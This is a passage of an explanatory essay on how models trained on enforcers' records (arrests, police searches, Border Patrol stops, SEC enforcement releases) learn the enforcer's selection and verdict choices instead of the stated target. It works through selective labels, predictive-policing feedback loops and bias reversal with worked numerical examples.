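# What models learn when training labels come from an interested enforcer

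## Targets, labels and the enforcer's choices

Many machine-learning models learn from records that an authority produced while enforcing rules. Models that forecast crime learn from arrests, models that pick tax returns for audit learn from earlier audits, and models that filter posts learn from what moderators took down. AI companies train their assistants partly on ratings that people gave under the company's own instructions. The *enforcer* is the authority that produced the records, which may be an agency, a prosecutor, a platform, a state or an AI company. Enforcers often gain or lose by what the records show. The model's user therefore has to ask whether the model has learned to recognise crime, fraud or harmful speech, or has learned whom the enforcer checks, how it decides and what it prefers.

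Supervised training, the method behind most of these models, starts from a table of past cases. Each row holds some features, written X (such as a person's age and address, or the text of a post), and one recorded value that the model is trained to output. Using only this table, the training program compares the model's output with the recorded value, adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap, and repeats this over thousands or millions of rows. For a new case, the finished model gives roughly the average recorded value among past cases with similar features. If 4 in 100 similar cases are recorded as "yes", the output is about 0.04.

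The *label*, L, is the recorded value. The *stated target*, Y, is what the public hears about, such as crime, fraud, child safety or helpfulness. Y often can't be recorded directly, so an organisation uses the data it has. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting gap a "proxy-construct mismatch". Its examples are graduation as a stand-in for academic success and hospital readmission as a stand-in for quality of care.

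The gap between L and Y matters for testing as well as for training. Developers usually test a model on rows they set aside before training, which carry the same kind of label as the rest. A high score therefore shows that the model reproduces L but does not establish that it predicts Y. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Ground(less) Truth* and recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues in which one imagines a model that predicts the label without error and asks what concerns remain. Those concerns are mostly about the gap between L and Y, and better modelling will not remove them.

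### Where the enforcer comes in

A city's food inspectorate cannot visit every kitchen, so it has a *selection policy*, a rule or habit for deciding which cases to look at. It may follow complaints, return to places it has fined before, or favour streets near its office. Inspectors also need a *verdict rule* to classify what they find as "pass" or "violation". The *enforcement objective* underlies both, and is the choice of which violations count and how much. If an inspectorate pursues missing paperwork and ignores vermin, a model trained on its labels will predict paperwork offences, even if the inspectors chose every kitchen at random and judged each one correctly by their own rules.

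An enforcer is *interested* when the labels affect its money, workload, reputation or political standing. An inspectorate that keeps its fines gains from each conviction, while one whose staff must write a thirty-page file for each conviction has a reason to seek fewer. Interest can therefore raise or lower the number of positive labels. It can do so without bad faith, because an office can drift toward the cases that suit it without anyone deciding to falsify a record.

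It also matters which mistakes the enforcer can see. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a microlending company whose loan officers decided on applications. The lender lost money when an officer approved a bad loan, and the default appeared in its repayment data. But the data couldn't show when an officer had refused someone who would have repaid, and that mistake mainly hurt the applicant. Such a lender has a strong reason to correct bad approvals but no record it could use to notice bad refusals.

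Errors of this sort behave differently from random noise. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat labelling as a form of measurement and separate errors caused by item difficulty, each labeller's stable tendencies, and passing lapses from tiredness or distraction. They write that machine-learning research commonly treats all disagreement among labellers as noise. Lapses tend to average out over many labels, but a tendency shared by a whole inspectorate does not. It may never show up as disagreement, because every inspector works from the same manual. High agreement is then evidence that inspectors follow a consistent rule, which could still be a bad one.

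Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that if the label differs from the truth only by independent, additive noise, giving the model more features will in general improve its predictions of the truth too. This need not hold when the error is systematic. They give the example of two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Suppose that where people live has little effect on whether they offend. The resident of the heavily policed neighbourhood has then probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences there to collect the same number of arrests. But a model trained on arrests will give that resident the higher score once it has neighbourhood as a feature. The higher score is right as a forecast of arrest but moves in the wrong direction as a forecast of crime,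 so the extra feature makes the model better at predicting L and worse at predicting Y.

### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

The selection policy produces *selective labels*, data in which the outcome is known only for the cases someone chose to act on. The standard example comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). A judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail, and researchers want to predict whether defendants will fail to return for their court date. They can see that outcome only for the defendants the judge released, because someone held in jail can't miss the date. The released defendants are also not a random sample, since the judge picked them, presumably for looking safe.

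Bail is a mild case in two respects. The judge's decision determines whether the outcome is observed, but does not determine whether a released defendant appears in court. A tax inspector both chooses which returns to audit and decides whether they contain violations. Bail data also show which outcomes are missing, whereas many enforcement records list only the violations found, and whoever builds the training table labels every other case "no violation".

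Three quantities are easy to confuse. C is 1 when the enforcer has checked a case and 0 when it has not.

- P(Y | X) is the chance that a person with features X has committed a violation. The stated target promises this.
- P(Y | X, C = 1) is the same chance among people with features X whom the enforcer decided to check. A model that trains only on checked cases estimates this, provided that the verdicts are right.
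- P(L | X) is the chance that a person with features X has a violation on record. A model that trains on everyone, with the unchecked counted as clean, estimates this.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that P(Y | X, C = 1), which the model estimates, differs from P(Y | X) because it covers only people for whom a human already expected the outcome. The two quantities are equal if, among people with the same recorded features, the decision to check is unrelated to guilt, in which case statisticians call the data "missing at random". A second condition is that every sort of person must have some chance of being checked. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that this often holds. In New Hampshire, for example, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model trained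 on released defendants has no data on such people and can only extrapolate.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' decision as the label where experts nearly always make the same call. This is reasonable when the consistency comes from expertise. With an interested enforcer it could do harm, because the method would label a neighbourhood that inspectors consistently skip as having no violations. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave consistency that comes from shared misconceptions or biases to later work.

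### Two districts

In a hypothetical example, two districts, North and South, have 1,000 residents each, and 100 (10%) in each have broken the same rule. The inspectorate has more staff in North, so it checks 400 randomly chosen residents there and 100 in South. We assume for now that its verdicts are always right, so on average it finds 40 violators in North and 10 in South.

Suppose the developer labels every unchecked resident as clean. The recorded rate is then 4% in North (40 in 1,000) and 1% in South (10 in 1,000). A model whose only feature is the district will rate a North resident as four times as risky as a South resident. That four-to-one ratio matches the ratio of checks, 400 to 100, so the only difference between the districts that the model has learned is the selection policy. The label is the product of the selection indicator and the true outcome, L = C × Y, and *Identification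 and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines it the same way.

Training only on the checked cases fixes this, because the inspectors chose names at random. The rate is then 40 in 400 for North and 10 in 100 for South, both equal to the true rate of 10%.

If inspectors in North misapply the verdict rule and convict 5% of the innocent people they check, 18 of the 360 innocent people are added to the 40 real violators. The recorded violation rate among the 400 people checked rises to 14.5%, while South's stays at 10%, so the error looks exactly like a real difference between the districts. Equal error rates in both districts would distort the results less. If inspectors in both convicted 5% of the innocent and cleared 5% of the guilty, both would show a rate of 14%. That rate is wrong, but the districts would still correctly appear equal, and anyone who knew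 the error rates could work back to 10%.

The enforcement objective can produce the same kind of gap even when no one makes a mistake. If 40 of the 100 violators in each district have only failed to renew a permit, and the South office has decided not to pursue lapsed permits, error-free random checks will find a violation rate of 10% in North and 6% in South.

Suppose South returns to the original rule, but its inspectors choose whom to check by a hunch instead of by lot. The hunch is based on something about how a person answers the door, which nobody writes down. Among the 100 people they check, the inspectors find 20 violators rather than the 10 expected from a random draw. The rate among checked cases in South is therefore 20%, twice the true rate of 10%. The other 80 violators are among the 900 unchecked people, where the rate is 8.9%.

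The size of this effect follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of guilt among the checked equal the odds in the whole district, multiplied by the share of violators who get a check and divided by the share of innocent people who get one. In South, the odds among the checked are 1/9 × 0.20 ÷ 0.089, or about 0.25, which is 20 guilty to 80 innocent. If violators and innocent people had the same chance of a check, the multiplier would be 1 and checking would not distort the odds. The developer cannot adjust for the hunch because X does not include it.

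All of this fits in one line. If s is the share of guilty people whom the inspectors convict once they check them, and f is the share of innocent people whom they convict, then

P(L = 1 | X) = P(C = 1 | X) × [s × P(Y = 1 | X, C = 1) + f × P(Y = 0 | X, C = 1)].

The selection policy affects both the chance of a check and who gets checked. The verdict rule sets s and f. The enforcement objective determines what inspectors count as Y = 1, which may differ from what the model's buyer means by it. The formula gives 0.4 × (0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90), or 5.8%, for North and 0.1 × 0.20, or 2%, for South with the hunch.

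Among checked cases, by contrast, the rates are 14.5% in North and 20% in South. The two districts are identical, but a data-cleaning decision determines which one looks worse. North looks nearly three times as bad as South if the developer counts unchecked cases as clean, while South looks worse if the developer drops them.

Unrecorded hunches also arise in real settings, even without an interested enforcer. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of the heart's electrical activity) for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Doctors confirm the condition with a catheter, and only in patients they already suspect of having it. Some forms leave clear marks on the ECG and others may leave none. A patient with an unremarkable ECG tends to get the catheter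 only if something else worried the doctor, such as the symptoms or a blood test. A normal-looking ECG can therefore be associated with disease among tested patients, although it is not in the population at large.

The researchers trained three models to predict which catheterised patients would later receive a stent or bypass. Among catheterised patients, the models had an AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, of between 0.740 and 0.770. Among untested patients, their AUROC was between 0.381 and 0.478, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

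Those two sets of scores are based on different outcomes. Untested patients have no catheter result, so Schubert and colleagues counted major cardiac events within 30 days, which can happen for other reasons. That could explain part of the drop. It does not easily explain scores below 0.5. It also does not easily explain why models trained on the forms of the disease that do show on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG unchanged, scored 0.310. The researchers also ran a simulation in which they calculated the ideal scores for tested patients from known probabilities, without fitting a model. The failure among untested patients appeared there too, so it does not come from poor estimation.

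### One set of records, several worlds

A developer who receives South's file sees 20 people marked as violators, 80 marked as clean and 900 blanks. The hunch produces that file, but quite different situations produce the same one.

| What is going on in South | True violation rate | How inspectors chose the 100 | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good hunch | 10% | by an unrecorded sign | all correct |
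| Widespread violation | 20% | by lot | all correct |
| Harsh verdicts | 10% | by lot | 10 of the 90 innocent people convicted |
| Few violators, all caught | 2% | on perfect tip-offs | all correct |

The records are the same in each row, and so is any model trained on them. Testing on held-out records cannot favour one of these explanations over another, because those records would also be the same.

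If every verdict is correct, South has at least the 20 violators whom inspectors found and at most those 20 plus all 900 unchecked residents. The true rate is therefore between 2% and 92%, and the width of that range, 90 percentage points, is the unchecked share of the population. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) sets out the general form of this reasoning, which goes back to a 1989 article by the economist Charles Manski. The rate for the whole population is a weighted average of the rates among checked and unchecked residents, and the data contain only the first. To get a single number, the analyst has to assume something about the unchecked residents, for instance that they resemble checked residents with the same features. That may be a good assumption, but the analyst cannot tell from the labels.

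Doubtful verdicts widen the range further, because some of the 20 may be innocent and some of the 80 guilty. Epidemiologists faced the same combination of problems in early 2020, when health services had tested only a small, unrepresentative part of the population for the new coronavirus and nobody was sure how accurate the tests were. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, set explicit limits on how selective testing was and how many infections the tests caught, then worked out which infection rates remained possible. Such limits are harder to defend for an enforcer, which, unlike a virus test, has a stake in the result.

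The same ambiguity affects judgements about models. In D'Amour's lending example, a model stricter than the loan officers is easy to assess on loans the officers granted but it would have refused, because those loans have repayment records. Loans the officers refused but the model would have granted have no such records. Without further assumptions, the model's measured advantage over the officers can therefore only be given as a range, which widens with the share of such loans. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives similar ranges for the size of a model's worst errors.

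More records of the same kind do not narrow the limits. If South had a million residents, of whom inspectors checked 100,000 and convicted 20,000, every row of the table above would scale up and the limits would still be 2% and 92%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates statistical imprecision, which larger samples reduce, from identification problems, which persist "when sample size grows without bound". Telling the target from the enforcer's policy is an identification problem. More years of the same records may even make the problem worse once a model selects the cases, because its selections determine which labels are collected next, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes.

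Other information can narrow the possibilities. A *random audit* checks cases drawn by chance, regardless of what the enforcer suspects. In South, it would find violations in about 10% of cases if inspectors had been following a good hunch, and in about 20% if violation is widespread. Harsh inspectors would also produce a figure of about 20%, because they would judge the new cases by the same rule. To distinguish harsh inspectors from widespread violation, a developer needs an *outside outcome*, a result that bears on the stated target and that the enforcer does not produce, such as a hospital's injury records. Variation among enforcers can help too, because if a strict and a lenient inspector receive comparable cases, differences in their records reflect the inspectors rather than the public. Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences among decision-makers, though the approach depends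 on the cases being comparable. None of these methods can settle how much an expired permit should count, which someone has to decide before measuring anything.

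## Police: arrests as a measure of crime

Place-based predictive policing software uses a police department's records of the times and places of past incidents to forecast where the most crime will occur. Commanders then send patrols there. The stated target is crime, but the training labels are police records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes "reported" incidents, which residents bring to the police, from "discovered" incidents, which officers come across on patrol. Officers can't discover incidents in streets they don't visit, so the patrol plan determines where discovered incidents can enter the data.

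PredPol, the best-known product of this kind, borrowed its arithmetic from seismology. An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely, and the model treats a crime the same way. Its forecast rate for region r at time t is

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

μ_r is the region's background rate, and the sum is over its past incidents, at times tᵢ. θ is the average number of further incidents each one sets off, and ω is how fast that effect fades. With made-up values of θ = 0.5 and ω = 0.1 per day, an incident today adds 0.05 incidents a day to the forecast, and a week from now it still adds about 0.025. The formula has no term for race, income or anything else about the residents. It also has no term for patrols, so a street's forecast can be high because it has a lot of crime or because it has a lot of police.

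Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on recorded drug incidents in Oakland, California, and compared its forecasts with a synthetic population of likely drug users built from public health data. West Oakland and the area near International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although, as The Markup (2021) noted, surveys find that people of all races use drugs at similar rates.

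From these data, Ensign and colleagues took the area with the most recorded drug incidents, which had 609, and an area picked at random, which had 7. Estimated drug use was 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.36 in the second. The first area therefore had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the second, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use.

PredPol replied that it does not forecast drug crime because drug offences "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers", as the company's MacDonald told the news site Mic for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This is a fair defence of the product, since Lum and Isaac had simulated a use that PredPol advised against. But the company also conceded that drug-crime labels can reflect selective enforcement.

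### The loop, round by round

Lum and Isaac also added the crimes that simulated patrols discovered to the data. The forecasts then drifted further from estimated drug use, and police kept returning to the same neighbourhoods. Ensign and colleagues explained why with an urn model, a standard device in probability theory.

In the model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for every incident on file, coloured by district. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour, so past discoveries set the odds of each patrol. If the officer finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of that colour. The model assumes that an officer in a district finds crime at exactly the true local rate, an assumption that favours the police. It initially leaves out residents' reports.

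Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in district A and 20% of the time in district B. Ensign and colleagues' ideal is to patrol each district in proportion to its crime, which here means sending a third of patrols to A and two-thirds to B. Both districts start with 10 recorded incidents. Each round has 100 patrols, which for simplicity find exactly the average number of crimes.

| Round | Patrols in A / B | Discoveries in A / B | File afterwards, A / B |
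|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 5.0 / 10.0 | 15.0 / 20.0 |
| 2 | 42.9 / 57.1 | 4.3 / 11.4 | 19.3 / 31.4 |
| 3 | 38.0 / 62.0 | 3.8 / 12.4 | 23.1 / 43.8 |
| 4 | 34.5 / 65.5 | 3.5 / 13.1 | 26.5 / 56.9 |
| 5 | 31.8 / 68.2 | 3.2 / 13.6 | 29.7 / 70.6 |

By round 5, B has more than its two-thirds, and nothing stops the drift there. B gains twice over, since a patrol there is more likely to find something and B also gets more patrols. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls and λ_A and λ_B the crime rates, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

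n_A λ_A ÷ (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

At the correct split of one to two, this comes to 1 in 5 rather than 1 in 3, so A's share keeps falling until B has all the patrols. In this example, B reaches 90% of patrols after about 60 rounds.

Ensign and colleagues proved that the district with the higher crime rate always ends up with virtually all the patrols, however small the difference. But the proof concerns the limit, which can take a very long time to approach. In their example, the crime rate is 10% in district A and 11% in district B. If both districts start with equal files and every round yields the average number of discoveries, B reaches 90% of patrols only once A's file has grown to about 3.5 billion times its original size. With a difference that small, a real department would mostly see the split in its old records preserved. The same is true when the rates are identical, though the final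 split then depends on luck as well as the starting file. If the file starts with 609 incidents in one district and 379 in the other, the first will keep about 62% of the patrols for good, despite having no more crime.

Patrols concentrate in one area faster when old records are discarded. PredPol trains on a limited window of recent data, so Ensign and colleagues gave each ball in their Oakland simulation a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Based on estimated drug use, the area with the most records should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the runner-up, and 61.0% when paired with the random area. In both cases, the urn moved toward sending it all patrols within 1,000 simulated days. They also ran the PredPol algorithm itself, retraining it every day on the previous 180 days of data. Over 300 simulated years, its forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at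 the right share, but they did not climb steadily to 100% either.

### Residents' reports and discarded discoveries

Residents can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby, so their reports add balls for both districts every day. This holds the loop back. Let w_r be the weight of reports in the file and w_d = 1 − w_r the weight of discoveries, and assume that reports also follow the true crime rates. A's long-run share of patrols is then

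x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ],

where λ* is the share A ought to have and κ is w_r(λ_A + λ_B) ÷ w_d(λ_B − λ_A), the strength of the reports relative to the difference in discoveries. In the example, λ* is one-third. With equal weights κ is 3, and A ends up with 26.8% of patrols instead of 33.3%. If reports make up only a tenth of the weight, A gets 8.9%. If they make up nine-tenths, it gets 32.5%. Reports therefore prevent the total takeover but never quite restore the right split as long as discoveries count at all and the crime rates differ.

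Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discoveries. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two colours differ. A district that gets 90% of patrols thus loses 90% of its discoveries, and one that gets 10% loses 10%. In round 5 above, this rule would keep 68.2% of A's 3.2 discoveries and 31.8% of B's 13.6, or about 2.2 and 4.3. That matches the true ratio of crime, one to two, as it would at any other split of patrols, because the patrol shares cancel out. Survey statisticians make an equivalent correction when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

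The filter changes only the input data, so a department could use it with PredPol without modifying the software. In the simulations, the filtered forecasts fluctuated widely around the correct shares, partly because the method discards so much data. When patrols are split 90–10 between two areas with equal crime rates, it discards 82% of all discoveries. The method also requires some patrols in every area.

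The more serious limitation is the assumption that a patrol finds crime at the true rate. If officers in one district search every teenager and officers in the other search nobody, the discovery rates will differ for reasons unrelated to crime, and the filter will preserve the difference. In the terms used earlier, the filter corrects the selection policy but not the verdict rule. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might not work without this assumption. Their urn model also keeps crime rates fixed, so it leaves out deterrence, which is the main reason departments buy the software.

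### When over-searching flatters the people searched

The urn model treats a street without patrols as a street without crime. Other models leave unchecked cases out of the training data, and police bias against a group can then make the model favor that group. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows this for police searches of pedestrians.

In a made-up example with 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pedestrians, half of each group look nervous and half look calm. Of the nervous ones, 30% carry contraband, and of the calm ones, 10% do, so the true rate is 20% in both groups. Officers can see who looks nervous but don't record it. They search white pedestrians if the chance of finding contraband is at least 25%, so they search only the nervous ones. They are prejudiced against Black pedestrians and search them if the chance is above 5%, so they search all of them. These are the predictions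 of three models that a data scientist might build from the resulting file, with race as the only feature.

| What the model predicts | Whom it trains on | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | People searched | 30% | 20% |
| A search | Everyone | 50% | 100% |
| A search that finds contraband | Everyone | 15% | 20% |

The first model rates Black pedestrians as lower risk because the officers' prejudice led them to search Black pedestrians who were behaving calmly, which lowered the find rate. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. The second model reproduces the prejudice directly, and the third reproduces it more weakly, by counting everyone the officers did not search as clean. Place-based policing data resembles the third model's data, because police discover nothing on streets they don't visit and the software treats those streets as having a low crime rate.

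In the general version, an officer gains 1 from finding contraband, loses c on each search and gains an extra τ, which represents prejudice, from searching a Black pedestrian. The officer therefore searches when the chance of a find exceeds c, or c − τ for Black pedestrians. Rambachan and Roth proved that as τ rises, the first model's risk estimates for Black pedestrians fall or stay the same, while those of the other two rise or stay the same. This result shows how the estimates change as prejudice increases, but does not establish that the first model is fair at any given level of prejudice.

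Reversal depends on several conditions. Outcomes must be known only for people whom officers searched, and officers must act on something the file leaves out, like the nerves in the example. The prejudice must take the form of a lower threshold for searching one group; Rambachan and Roth note that stereotypes, or less accurate judgements about one group, might produce a different result. The prejudice must also affect only the decision to search. If officers plant evidence on some people or overlook it on others, the contraband label is wrong and the result no longer applies. Finally, the model must include race or features that reveal it. Without them, the effect can go either way, depending on whom the extra searches add to the data. The results still hold under fairly mild conditions if officers' judgement contains random error.

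The second and third models inherit prejudice under a weaker assumption, that more prejudice means more searches. This is enough because every additional search raises the recorded number of searches and cannot lower the number of finds.

Rambachan and Roth then tested the theory on New York City's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only stops that had led to a search and withheld the officer's stated reason for the stop from the final models, so that it could represent the unrecorded hunch. They simulated different degrees of prejudice by keeping half of the searches each time and varying the African American share of that half from 80% to 95%. As the simulated prejudice grew, the contraband model placed fewer African Americans in the top half of predicted risk, and the other two models placed more. The simulation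 confirms that the mechanism works in realistic data. It can't establish how prejudiced the actual officers were, and it assumes that they accurately reported what they found.

An arrest is partly a decision about whom to stop and partly a finding about what that person did, so a model trained on arrests could inherit bias from the decision and reverse it through the finding. A researcher would need to know how the department compiled the arrest data to predict even the direction of the error.

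### Why more predictors can hurt

The same dependence on the label decides which features a model should have. The earlier example of two people with equal arrest records, one of them from a heavily policed neighbourhood, came from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, who turned it into a rule. Take a model with features X and consider adding a feature Z. If, among people with the same X, Z goes up with the label but down with the true outcome, then leaving Z out will generally improve predictions of the truth. (Strictly, the rule holds for models in which Z enters linearly.)

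Neighbourhood can meet this condition even when it has almost no effect on crime, because the model already includes past arrests, which depend on both offending and policing. For a given number of arrests, heavier policing implies less offending.

A study used data on 25,918 people whom police in a large US county had arrested for felonies between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests. The other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending many times, varying the assumed link between district and crime for people of the same age and arrest record. The smaller model predicted simulated crime better whenever that link was negative, and the larger one did better when it was clearly positive. The choice between the models therefore depends on the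 sign of the link, which remains an assumption for that county.

They had firmer evidence from medicine, where a dataset included both a flawed label (the cost of a patient's care) and a measure of actual need. A model with 128 predictors identified more high-need patients than one with 150 at every programme size they tried.

Developers can leave neighbourhood out of a risk score for individuals, but not out of a place-based forecast, which makes predictions about places. They have to change the forecast's labels instead.

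### Los Angeles, and the case for victims' reports

PredPol's founders could cite a field experiment in response to the simulations. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), Mohler, Short and colleagues tested the aftershock model in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department and two in Kent, England. The model outperformed human crime analysts' hot-spot maps and modestly reduced crime. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* points out that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol, and that a randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

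Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests by race in a Los Angeles trial in which either software or analysts chose the hot spots. People of colour made up about the same share of arrests either way. The simulations can't supply this kind of evidence, because it comes from arrests that officers actually made. The result counts against the claim that switching from analysts to software makes arrests more racially skewed, at least over the length of a trial.

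But the analysts also work from police records. If those records reflect past patrols, both methods start with the same skew, and one would expect equal arrest shares. The trial had no arm that sent patrols to places chosen at random or by a survey of victims, so it couldn't measure how far either method was from the actual distribution of crime. A feedback loop also builds up over many rounds of retraining, and a comparison of two methods used side by side in the same divisions may not detect it.

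The stronger defence of PredPol is that it concentrates on offences such as car theft, which victims have a reason to report. In the urn model, a file made up entirely of residents' reports produces no feedback loop. It can still be wrong. If victims in district A reported their crimes at half the rate of victims in B, A's share of the file would be 20% rather than the correct 33%. That error is large, but it would stay the same from year to year. An analyst could estimate it from a survey that asks people about crimes they never reported, although a survey of victims cannot correct the part of the file that comes from crimes police discover themselves.

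Police-generated records and victims' reports are not always easy to separate, because a "crime report" can be an officer's write-up of a drug deal or a shopkeeper's phone call. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explains that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports, and that the article had simplified its language for general readers. A developer who wants only victims' reports has to know who started each entry.

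### The Border Patrol's suspicious journeys

The US Border Patrol now selects drivers by their travel patterns, and its labels are harder to examine than Oakland's. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a network of cameras that read licence plates far into the country's interior. An algorithm flags vehicles by where they came from, where they are going and which route they took. Agents may then tip off local police, who stop the driver for speeding or a dangling air freshener. Officers call these "whisper stops" because the stated reason conceals the tip.

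In 2022 sheriff's deputies near San Antonio stopped Alek Schott, who had driven from Houston to a business meeting and stayed overnight in a hotel 80 miles from the border. They held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens," the deputy said. A former agent in California said he succeeded in finding contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no seizure based on plate patterns alone. These statements could all be true, since the men were talking about different places and different ways of choosing cars. None comes with a count of stops or the find rate for cars stopped at random, so they can't show whether the patterns pick out smugglers.

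Some Border Patrol analysts use financial data as well as travel data. Cox (2026), in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, revealed that at least two Border Patrol sectors have Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. In May 2026 an analyst on one of these teams passed on a tip about Kyle Olson, a worker on a licensed Californian cannabis farm who was driving home to Wisconsin. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, the tip cited "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". A Montana trooper stopped Olson over an obstructed number plate, and prosecutors later charged him with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. In November, Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, cited pattern-based stops in California,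 Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin.

Customs and Border Protection, the parent agency, told the Associated Press that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and constitutional protections govern its plate readers. It refuses to discuss its analytical methods, data sources or targeting criteria, citing national and operational security. The secrecy has some justification, since smugglers who knew the criteria would change their routes, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing what the labels are, or whether there are any. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines an odd route. It may have learned from the results of earlier stops, but it may equally apply rules that agents wrote, or flag statistically unusual journeys, which requires no labels. One former official likened the system to a more sophisticated version of the hunches agents used to form in the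 field.

If the agency does train on results, its choice of result determines which stops count as successes. Police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a delivery driver, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, at the Border Patrol's request in February 2025. They found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering over thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and dropped their attempt to keep the money. His stop would count as a success if the training file recorded arrests, but as a failure if it recorded convictions. Schott would not appear in either file, so a developer using one would not learn that his journey was innocent unless someone had logged the search that found nothing.

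The agencies also have a stake in which records they keep. Congress has allotted $450 million over four years to a grant programme that pays local forces for plate readers and for overtime on Border Patrol priorities, and agencies can make a better case for such money with a record full of arrests than with one full of empty searches. Court outcomes would be a more independent label, but secrecy distorts them too. Former officials told the Associated Press that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges rather than reveal where its cameras were and how it used them, so a conviction may be missing because the driver was innocent or because the agency wanted to protect its method.

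## Prosecutions: securities enforcement as a measure of fraud

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices listed companies, discloses far more about its cases than the Border Patrol does. When it takes action over false accounts, it usually issues an Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Release, a public document that typically identifies the company, the years affected and the accounting treatment at fault. Researchers who train models to detect accounting fraud use these releases as positive labels and treat companies without one as honest.

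Researchers have few alternatives to the SEC's enforcement releases as a source of labels. Yust explains in *Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement* that nobody can observe whether most companies commit fraud, companies rarely admit it, and trials that prove it are almost non-existent. The releases are free, go back to 1982, and are easy to match to the figures in companies' annual accounts, which supply the features.

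Jofre and Gerlach (2018) built a typical training set in *Fighting Accounting Fraud Through Forensic Data Analytics*. They collected 1,594 company-years of fraud from SEC releases and paired each with a randomly chosen "non-fraud" company-year from the same industry and year.

### From false accounts to a published release

Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *Do the SEC’s Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, list what has to happen before a company enters their data as a misreporter that the SEC pursued. The company breaks accounting rules, it corrects (or "restates") its accounts, the SEC decides to investigate, and the SEC decides to bring an action. If the SEC never charges an honest company, the chance of a label is a product:

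P(L = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(exposed) × P(investigated) × P(charged),

where each chance assumes that the company has reached the stage before. In the earlier example, unequal checking made two identical districts look different. Unequal chances at the last three stages can even reverse a ranking. Suppose that 10% of small companies and 6% of large ones commit fraud, but a fraud has a 20% chance of ending in a release at a small company and a 50% chance at a large one. The recorded rates are then 2% and 3%, and the model ranks the large companies as riskier.

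Before the SEC can act on a misstatement, someone has to notice it, such as an auditor, a short-seller, a journalist or an employee. Misstatements take two to three years to surface on average. The SEC relies on tips, and Kedia and Rajgopal suggest that employees who work near one of its offices are more likely to send them.

The SEC then has to choose which cases to pursue. Kedia and Rajgopal examined 331 companies that lowered their reported profits in restatements between January 1997 and June 2002. Only 23% faced SEC enforcement, though some of the others had probably made honest mistakes.

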